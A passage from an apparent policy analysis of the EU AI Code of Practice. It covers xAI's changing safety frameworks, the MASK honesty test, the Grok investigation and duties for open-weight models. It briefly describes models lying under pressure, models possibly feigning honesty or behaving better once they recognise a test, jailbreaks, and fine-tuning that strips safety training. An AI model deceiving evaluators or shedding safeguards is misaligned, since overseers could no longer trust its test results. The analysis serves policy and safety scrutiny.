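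Copyright has no such overlap. The nearest public document is a disclosure that xAI attached to its December 2025 framework to comply with a California law. In it, xAI lists broad sources, such as public internet data, purchased datasets and user data, and states that it has the necessary rights. It doesn't mention websites that have reserved their rights against data mining, although the Act requires a copyright policy to respect those reservations.

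### Closer to the Code, with fewer numbers

When xAI announced its signature, it had only a draft safety framework. xAI (2025) had published the draft, which covered only future models, in February and promised an update within three months. xAI (2025) took six months to release the update, publishing its first final version, the Risk Management Framework, on 20 August, three weeks after the announcement. In December, xAI (2025) renamed it the Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework and adapted it to California's Senate Bill 53. xAI (2026) then rewrote it around the Code, effective 30 June 2026.

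| Subject | August and December 2025 | June 2026 | The Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risks | Malicious use (mainly CBRN and cyber) and loss of control | CBRN, cyber, loss of control and harmful manipulation | The same four, plus any others the company identifies |
| Criteria for accepting a risk | Two numerical limits on a model's behaviour | Risk tiers and safety margins, with no details | Measurable tiers based on capabilities, with a safety margin |
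| Decision to go ahead | Benefits may outweigh a risk that a benchmark reveals | Only if the risks are acceptable | Only if the risks are acceptable |
| Full risk assessment | No fixed interval | At least once a year | Before release, then at least every six months for the most capable models, with exceptions |
| Attackers to keep out | A "motivated non-state actor" | Non-state groups, insiders and states | Non-state groups, insiders and other expected attackers |
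| Responsibility | Unnamed "risk owners", who from December also carry out audits | Unnamed "risk owners" | Separate people for ownership, monitoring and assurance |
| Incidents | xAI "may" notify law enforcement | xAI will report to authorities when the law requires it | First report within 2 to 15 days |

As written, the 2026 version matches the Code much more closely. xAI added manipulation to the risks it covers and dropped the passage that let it weigh a model's benefits against its risks. It also promised a Security Goal that includes state-sponsored attackers, which is more than the Code's fixed minimum.

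The same rewrite removed much of the useful detail. In 2025, xAI named the tests it used and listed the five critical steps towards a biological or chemical weapon where its filters should block a user. One was getting around controls on supplies. It also explained that it considered the nuclear risk acceptable because its models had probably not trained on secret information and governments tightly control the materials. In 2026 it says only that it has developed risk scenarios and may use public and internal benchmarks. It describes no specific tests or safeguards for manipulation.

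Both numerical limits are also gone from the published text, so outsiders can no longer check xAI's criteria against its test results, as they could in 2025. The AI Office may have a fuller text that includes measurable tiers.

Some of the new commitments are also looser than the Code. xAI commits to a full assessment at least once a year, which is too infrequent for a model that remains the flagship while its abilities or tools change. A yearly minimum is even less adequate at xAI's current pace, since Grok 4.6 came out in August 2026, only a month after the previous flagship. xAI does make evaluations a condition of public release, but it says it "may" run smaller tests after a serious incident or a model update. Under the Code, either event can require a new full assessment.

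xAI has changed least on responsibility. It has always assigned risks to "risk owners" without naming a post, a board committee or an executive who monitors the owners. In the December 2025 version, the owners also did the periodic audits, so they would have been checking their own work. The 2026 version mentions compliance reviews but doesn't specify who does them. It also drops the promise in both 2025 versions that employees could report breaches of the framework anonymously without retaliation, although Californian law still requires an anonymous channel.

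xAI's new rule on incidents is firmer than the old one, because it replaces "may" with "will". However, it covers only incidents that are "reportable under applicable laws and regulations". A company that follows this wording could stay silent about incidents during development, which Commitment 9 covers but the Act may not.

### The limit on lying

Under one of the two numerical limits from 2025, xAI would accept the risk of losing control of a model if the model lied in fewer than half of the cases on a test called MASK.

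The test puts the same question to a model twice, once neutrally and once under pressure to give a particular answer. In one example, the model plays a marketing assistant at San Diego Zoo in 2022, and a tourist asks whether the zoo has living woolly mammoths. If the model answers yes under pressure but no when asked neutrally, it has lied.

Suppose a model faces 1,000 such questions and lies in 480 of them. Its score of 48% is below the limit. The score is measurable, as Measure 4.1 requires, and anyone with the test can repeat it. Several things are still missing before it could justify releasing the model:

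- **A capability.** The Code's tiers must depend at least on what a model can do, and lying is a tendency. A weak model that lies constantly may be harmless, while a model that can copy itself to other computers may be dangerous even if it rarely lies.
- **A link to the harm.** MASK measures whether a model will say false things when its instructions push it to. Loss of control is mostly about models that pursue aims of their own, and those might answer honestly on a test to gain trust.
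- **A reason for choosing half.** xAI doesn't explain why 48% would be acceptable and 52% wouldn't.
- **A safety margin.** With 1,000 questions, chance alone could move the score by about three percentage points, enough to cross the limit. A model may also recognise the test and behave better than usual, a problem that xAI itself acknowledges.

The limit is also looser than it sounds, because a model could meet it without giving a single honest answer, by evading questions instead of lying. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on the AI Lab Watch blog, reports that an earlier model, Grok 2, lied in 63% of cases and was honest in only 14%. In the rest, it mostly evaded the question.

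xAI soon had to apply the limit. About a week after publishing it, the company released Grok Code Fast 1, a model for programmers, with a score of 71.9%. xAI argued that the model was less capable than Grok 4 in dangerous areas and that few people would use it as a general assistant. Both points are relevant to the risk, but the framework had no exception for either. xAI had in effect set a new criterion after seeing the result.

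It isn't clear that the safety chapter covered a model of this size. If it did, xAI could have tried to show that the model was "similarly safe or safer" than Grok 4. xAI would then have had to explain why exceeding its own limit for loss of control made no material difference to that risk.

The other limit was better chosen because it directly measures a safeguard against a particular harm. xAI promised that its models would answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. But a user can keep trying, and if each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, 20 attempts would give a 64% chance of at least one answer. Someone who found a reliable jailbreak could use it every time. xAI didn't specify whether the limit applied to users who were trying to get around the safeguards.

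### Support for safety rules, or a cheap promise

Some observers took the signature at face value. Outlook Business' *Elon Musk's xAI Commits to EU's AI Act Safety Chapter* (2025) described it as a signal of support for measures against AI risk. A speaker in *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, counted xAI among the signatories "that matter". xAI could have signed nothing, as Meta did, but it chose the chapter that CSET considered far ahead of industry practice. Musk has also worried publicly about AI risk for years.

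xAI's publications since then support this view. It published a final framework within weeks and later reorganised it around the Code's process. Signatories can withdraw at any time, but in September 2026, after the AI Office had gained the power to impose fines, the European Commission still listed xAI as a signatory of the safety chapter.

On a sceptical reading, signing gave xAI good publicity when its safety record was drawing criticism, and added little immediate burden because the Act's safety duties applied anyway and fines were a year away. In July 2025, two weeks before the announcement, Fortune (2025) reported that xAI had released Grok 4 without a safety report. The same article cited the Future of Life Institute's finding that all the major companies, including xAI, lacked robust safety strategies. SaferAI's researchers later gave xAI's framework 16%, about half of Anthropic's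 score.

xAI's conduct in the following weeks gave the sceptics more material. The AI Lab Watch post reports that Grok 4 still answered a plain request for instructions to make a nerve agent after xAI had claimed to have safeguards in place, though it later stopped doing so. The post also doubts that xAI could keep out a motivated non-state attacker, as the company claimed. On the day xAI made that claim, the press reported that it had accidentally published hundreds of thousands of Grok conversations. A week later, Musk said that an engineer had taken the company's entire code. Neither case involved model weights, but both suggest weak control over sensitive data.

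This evidence is from August 2025, so it is a poor guide to xAI's safeguards a year later. Even a committed signatory would have needed time to catch up, and the Commission had promised to allow for that. The evidence on the other side is newer but consists almost entirely of xAI's own promises. On balance, the signature has clearly changed how xAI describes its risk management, but there is little public evidence of how far it has changed the work. Signing without following through has also become riskier, because the AI Office can now compare the unredacted framework with xAI's tests and decisions.

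### The investigation of Grok on X

On 26 January 2026, the Commission opened a formal investigation of X, Musk's social media platform, over its use of Grok. People had used the chatbot to make manipulated sexualised images, often of women and minors (Jones, 2026, *EU opens probe into Musk's Grok chatbot*).

The investigation falls under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, not the AI Act or the Code. The European Commission says in *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) that the investigation will determine whether X properly assessed and mitigated the risks of building Grok into its service in the EU. Bellissens (2026), in *European Commission investigates Grok's DSA compliance*, identifies the legal basis as Articles 34 and 35, which require X to deal with systemic risks from its services. "Systemic risk"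 has a different meaning there than in the Code, because it concerns a platform and doesn't depend on the most advanced AI capabilities. A finding against X wouldn't establish that xAI had broken the Code.

The Code lists child sexual abuse material as an example of a further risk to consider, but xAI could probably exclude this risk after an analysis, since less advanced models can also make such images. xAI's June 2026 framework doesn't mention the subject.

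The case also bears on xAI's argument, in both of its 2025 frameworks, that running Grok in public on X helped the company notice risks and respond to them quickly. xAI dropped this argument from the 2026 version, though it still counts public comments on X among its sources of warnings.

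## How the Code fits open-weight models

Most of the safeguards described so far work because the developer runs the model on its own servers. Users run an open-weight model themselves. They can study it, adapt it to a little-spoken language or keep sensitive data on their own premises, but they can also remove its safeguards without the developer noticing. The AI Act relaxes some duties for open models, but not those the safety chapter covers.

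### The open-source exemption

Under Article 53(2) of the Act, providers of open-source models don't have to write technical documentation or supply information to the companies that build on their models. They still need a copyright policy and a summary of the training content (Arab 48, *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي*, 2026).

Constantin (2026) reports in *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier* that, to qualify, a developer must publish the model's weights, its architecture and information on its use under a free and open licence. A model that anyone can download may therefore fail to qualify because its licence restricts how people can use it.

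The exemption doesn't apply to models with systemic risk. The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) likewise excused open-source models from its transparency section only if they had no systemic risk, and it excused no providers from its copyright section.

There is good reason not to extend the exemption to the safety duties. Anyone can inspect a published model and learn much of what its documentation would say, so the public loses little if the developer doesn't write it. But the weights don't show whether the developer tested the model for dangerous abilities, or why it considered the risk acceptable. Publishing the weights also makes a dangerous model much harder to control, so a safety exemption would apply where developers' mistakes are hardest to correct.

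### One release, from testing to download

If a signatory plans to publish the weights of a systemic-risk model that is good at finding software flaws, that plan affects the risk assessment. Appendix 1.3.3 in the Future of Life Institute's edition of the chapter lists a model's release strategy, and how easily an attacker could remove its guardrails, among the possible sources of systemic risk.

Planning to release a model's weights also changes how the developer has to test it. Appendix 3.2 requires a developer to draw out a model's abilities at least as well as the people likely to misuse it could. Attackers of a hosted model mostly have to rely on prompts, but anyone who has the weights can retrain the model. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev et al., 2026) distinguishes four kinds of user, from ordinary people who rely on ready-made tools to teams with resources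 comparable to the developer's. The least skilled users don't have to retrain anything, because a skilled team can remove the safeguards and upload the altered model for others to use. The developer therefore has to test for what the most capable group could do, even if it is mainly worried about amateurs.

Measure 5.1 requires safeguards that can withstand attacks such as fine-tuning (further training on a small set of examples), "taking into account the model's release and distribution strategy". The table covers five of the safeguards that the measure gives as examples.

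| Safeguard | On the developer's servers | After anyone can download the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering the training data | Limits what the model knows | Still works, unless a user supplies the missing information |
| Filtering requests and answers | The developer can update the filter at any time | The user can switch it off |
| Training the model to refuse | Helps, although some prompts get around it | A little retraining can remove it |
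| Opening access in stages | The developer can stop or go back | Works only until publication |
| Safety tools for other companies | Useful | Useful to those who choose to run them |

Tse and colleagues review the research on how long such safeguards last. A small number of harmful examples can undo a model's safety training, and an attacker can get the model to write them. Attempts to make a trained model forget dangerous knowledge have also worked poorly, and in one case retraining on as few as ten unrelated examples brought the knowledge back. Models resist these attacks far better when their developers removed hazardous material from the training data beforehand, and they perform just as well on unrelated tasks. But such a model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it in a prompt or through a search tool.

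When a developer sets its safety margin for an open-weight model, it should assume that somebody will switch off every safeguard in the table that a user can remove. Two companies with equally capable models could therefore reach different decisions about whether the risk is acceptable. If the risk is acceptable only with close monitoring, a company that offers its model through an interface can monitor it, but a company that wants to publish the weights can't do so unless it finds a safeguard that works as well without monitoring. Tse and colleagues similarly recommend treating an open-weight model as having crossed a threshold at a lower level of capability than a hosted one.

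**Recall.** Measure 4.2 lists withdrawing or recalling a model among the steps a signatory takes, "as necessary", if a risk becomes unacceptable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that nobody can recall weights once a developer has released them. The developer can delete its own copy and ask platforms such as Hugging Face to delete theirs, but it can't reach copies on private computers. If someone discovers a new way to misuse the model a year later, a company that hosts its model can add a filter, while an open-weight developer can publish a safer version but can't make anyone install it.

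The developer therefore has to assess a model's risks correctly before it publishes the weights. Measure 4.2 requires signatories to deal with risks that look likely to become unacceptable soon, but people may keep using a downloaded model for years. The Code doesn't specify how far ahead the developer has to look.

Someone who removes a model's safeguards uses far less than a third of the original training compute, so the Commission wouldn't normally treat them as a provider. Under the chapter, only the original developer has to consider what altered copies might do, and it must do so in advance.

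**Security.** Commitment 6 requires the developer to protect the weights until it publishes them. This matters even when the company plans to release the model, because a thief could release it before the safety tests are finished, and the company might decide not to publish after seeing the results. On the most sensible reading, publishing one version ends the duty only for that version, so the developer would still have to protect a version it had made for its testers that doesn't refuse requests.

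The developer of an open-weight model has no logs of what people do with downloaded copies, but it must still monitor the model under Measure 3.5 of the Code. Most of the eleven monitoring methods the Code gives as examples, such as bug bounties and searches of known malware, don't need logs. Tse and colleagues also suggest studying how people misuse similar hosted models and checking altered versions of the model on public platforms. A developer that also offers the model through its own service has to monitor it there, but would probably miss careful criminals, who can download a copy instead.

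Under the glossary's definition, this monitoring ends when the developer retires the model from the market, but downloaded copies will still work. A company could therefore stop monitoring while many people still use its model.

Incident tracking under Measure 9.1 relies on similar outside sources. If criminals use a downloaded model to attack a hospital, the developer may first read about it in the press and be unable to tell whether they used its model, an altered copy or a competitor's. Researchers have developed fingerprints that identify a model's descendants, but a determined user can remove them. Under the Code, signatories need only provide information to the best of their knowledge, so a report with large gaps can comply, though it would be much less useful to the AI Office than one based on the criminals' prompts.

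### Where openness helps

Outside evaluation after release is easier with open-weight models. Measure 3.5 requires signatories to give enough independent evaluators free access to their most capable models, and publishing the weights counts as one way to do this. Evaluators who have the weights can run tests that an interface doesn't allow, such as examining the model's internal workings or retraining it to see which safeguards survive. The company also can't revoke their access if it dislikes their findings.

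The Commission's Joint Research Centre is testing Chinese open-weight models on its own secure computers without having negotiated special access with the developers, according to LB.ua's *У Європі дослідники з кібербезпеки тестують китайські моделі штучного інтелекту* (2026), which cites Politico. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, is also testing several Chinese models, but it had to get access from the American companies to test the leading closed models.

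Publishing the weights doesn't meet every evaluation requirement. Evaluators should also get the version with the fewest safeguards, if the developer has one. Under Appendix 3.5, outsiders must normally test the model before it reaches the market, so the developer has to give some of them private access first. Joint Research Centre tests after publication can't replace these earlier external tests.

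### When a better open model exists

Commitment 6 also exempts any model whose capabilities are "inferior to the capabilities of at least one model" that people can download. The exemption also covers closed models, where it matters most. A thief gains little by stealing a model if a better one is available for free.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that open models trailed the most advanced ones by about four months. If that gap holds, a model that leads the field at release needs protection under Commitment 6 for about four months afterwards. A model two months behind the leaders needs it for about two months, and one more than four months behind is exempt from the start.

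OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, so on this estimate the exemption would cover it from about early January 2027. If the true gap were eight months, the exemption would start in early May. A company that replaced its flagship every 110 days, the pace Gomez and colleagues cite, would mostly have to protect its newest model and the successors it was still developing.

These dates are rough, partly because the Code doesn't specify which capabilities count. Epoch's figure describes the overall gap, and a model that trails overall can still lead in one dangerous skill. Suppose an open model beats a closed one on most tests, but the open model's developer removed hazardous biology from its training data. Someone who wanted to make a pathogen would still have good reason to steal the closed model.

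The exemption makes the most sense if a model qualifies only when a single open model beats it in every ability relevant to its systemic risks. The text supports this reading. Signatories must interpret the chapter in light of its purpose, which is to assess and reduce those risks, and the glossary says that comparisons under Commitment 6 are between single versions. A company therefore couldn't cite one open model that was better at biology and another that was better at hacking. On this reading, GPT-6 Astra would need protection until an open model surpassed its unusual cyber abilities, which could take much longer than four months.

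A signatory's security duty can also end because of a decision by a company that never signed the Code. If a Chinese developer published the weights of a model stronger than everyone else's, every signatory could stop following Commitment 6 for its existing models, arguing that their theft would now add little to the danger. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that small increases of this kind can add up to a large one. Article 55 of the Act requires adequate cybersecurity for every model with systemic risk and makes no exception for those that an open-weight model has overtaken. An exempt company would therefore be unwise to drop its protection altogether, and it would still have to meet the chapter's other requirements, including tests, safeguards and reports to the AI Office.

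### Meta, Mistral and the Chinese developers

Meta changed its plans for publishing weights several times in 2026. It kept the first Muse Spark closed in April, then in August published the weights of Muse Glimmer, a much smaller model that runs on a single graphics card. According to *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026), Meta released Muse Spark 1.3 on 2 September without having decided whether to publish its weights, although it still planned to publish those of version 1.2. When Muse Wonder came out on 12 October, Meta again didn't say whether it would publish the weights.

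Later that month, Meta published the weights of another model, Muse Spark Open, and said it wanted to keep Muse Wonder proprietary. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, said the company generally doesn't open its most advanced technology, for security and performance reasons, according to TechCentral.ie's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*. Withholding the weights of advanced models resembles one of the safeguards suggested in Measure 5.1, which is to not publish a model's weights at first.

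Mistral offered a preview of Mistral Large 4 through its own interface on 6 October and published the weights on 29 October, according to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*.

| Model | Weights | Licence | Developer's position on the safety chapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Glimmer | published | Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence | not signed |
| Muse Spark Open | published | Larger companies need a separate agreement to sell access | not signed |
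| Muse Wonder | closed | none for the weights | not signed |
| Mistral Large 4 | published | Companies need a separate licence to offer it as a service | signed |
| DeepSeek's open models | published | similar to MIT, a permissive licence | not signed |

Muse Glimmer is the Meta model most likely to qualify for the exemption in Article 53(2), because it has a standard licence and is probably too small to pose a systemic risk. TechCentral.ie suggests that Meta's strategy for Muse Spark Open also fits the exemption, but its licence makes this doubtful. Companies with more than $20 million in annual revenue must sign a separate agreement before they sell access to the model, according to Financial Express' *Meta Muse Spark Open is trending on social media*. Mistral's licence has a similar restriction.

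It is harder to determine whether either model has systemic risk. A common rule of thumb estimates the number of operations used in training as six times the number of active parameters times the number of tokens (fragments of text) in the training data. Muse Spark Open uses 42 billion of its 816 billion parameters at a time, so Meta would reach the Act's threshold of 10^25 operations with about 40 trillion tokens. Mistral Large 4 uses about 52 billion, so Mistral would need about 32 trillion. Some developers have trained models on that much text, and later stages of training add more operations. Either model could therefore be above or below the threshold, and news.at found nothing in Mistral's documents on how the company classifies its model.

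Constantin wrote that Meta's obligations under the Act for Muse Wonder would depend on whether it published the weights. This is true only if the model has no systemic risk, which would be surprising, since Meta says it matches ChatGPT and Claude. If it does have systemic risk, Meta must provide the full documentation and meet all four safety duties whether or not it publishes the weights.

Mistral's signature doesn't settle whether Large 4 is a model with systemic risk, since the European Commission lets companies without such models sign the safety chapter voluntarily. Mistral reports that Large 4 refuses 96.6% of malicious requests about cyberattacks. That is useful evidence about the model as released, but if the chapter applies, Measure 5.1 also calls for evidence about what happens after someone has retrained it. Mistral admits that the model could make real attacks easier and says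 that it adapted the safeguards accordingly.

Mistral also acknowledges in the model card that Chinese open models score higher than Large 4 on a general index. If general ability were the criterion, Commitment 6 would not have required Mistral to protect the weights even before publishing them. But the specialised version that Mistral offers to selected security partners could be better at cyber work than any model available for download, and Mistral would then have to keep protecting it.

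Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.AI, China's leading developers of open models, were not on the European Commission's list of signatories to the Code in September 2026. The AI Act still applies to them if they put their models on the EU market, and Arab 48 reports that Chinese companies were among those that received the AI Office's requests for information in August. The Commission could fine such a company or demand that it withdraw a model, but neither step would remove copies that Europeans had already downloaded.

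Z.AI's conduct shows that a company can follow part of the Code without signing it. Z.AI helped write the framework by Tse and colleagues, which describes how the company released its GLM-5.3 model. Citing the danger of misuse, Z.AI first let selected security partners evaluate the model, then widened access, and published the weights only after it completed its safety evaluations. This is very close to the staged access in Measure 5.1. But the framework leaves loss of control out of the risks it identifies, because Tse and colleagues found no substantial evidence that open release makes that risk worse. A signatory couldn't leave out loss of control, which is one of the Code's four specified risks.

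### Whether the Code assumes a hosted model

Open-weight developers can argue that the chapter was written for models served through an interface. The three models the chairs named as typical, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, were all closed. Filtering requests, recalling a model and tracing an incident to particular prompts all require control that an open-weight developer gives up. A company that serves its model through an interface can correct a mistake after release, so it can accept a risk that an open-weight developer with the same model can't. On this view, the Code favours companies that keep their models closed.

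The Code asks for results and lets companies choose methods that suit how they release their models. Measure 5.1 refers to the release strategy, the methods in Measure 3.5 are examples, and recall is one option among several. One of the monitoring examples specifically mentions models whose weights are not public, so the drafters evidently considered both kinds. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) interprets the Code as encouraging open-weight developers to concentrate on safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to the companies that use their models. The Code's Safety and Security chapter doesn't state that emphasis, but it follows from developers' loss of control once the weights are published.

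The reply is right that the Code's text lets an open-weight developer carry out nearly every measure in some form. For a model of moderate ability, the extra work should be manageable. If a model reaches a dangerous tier, however, being able to choose methods may not help, because researchers don't yet know how to make most safeguards survive retraining. The Code would then in effect prevent the company from publishing the weights. That restriction would result from the model's danger, not a drafting mistake, but the burden falls almost entirely on open developers.

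Whether the burden is fair depends partly on what the public loses when a company keeps a model closed. Hugging Face used a Chinese open-weight model to defend itself against OpenAI's agents in July 2026 because closed models restricted cybersecurity work, according to The Straits Times' *Meta launches new AI model, champions open-weight push*. Under the Code, a company can't use such benefits to justify accepting a risk, but the balance between attack and defence counts among the factors that affect systemic risk. A developer could therefore argue that publishing a model would help defenders enough to reduce the overall risk, but it would have to show this before release and include a safety margin in case it was wrong.
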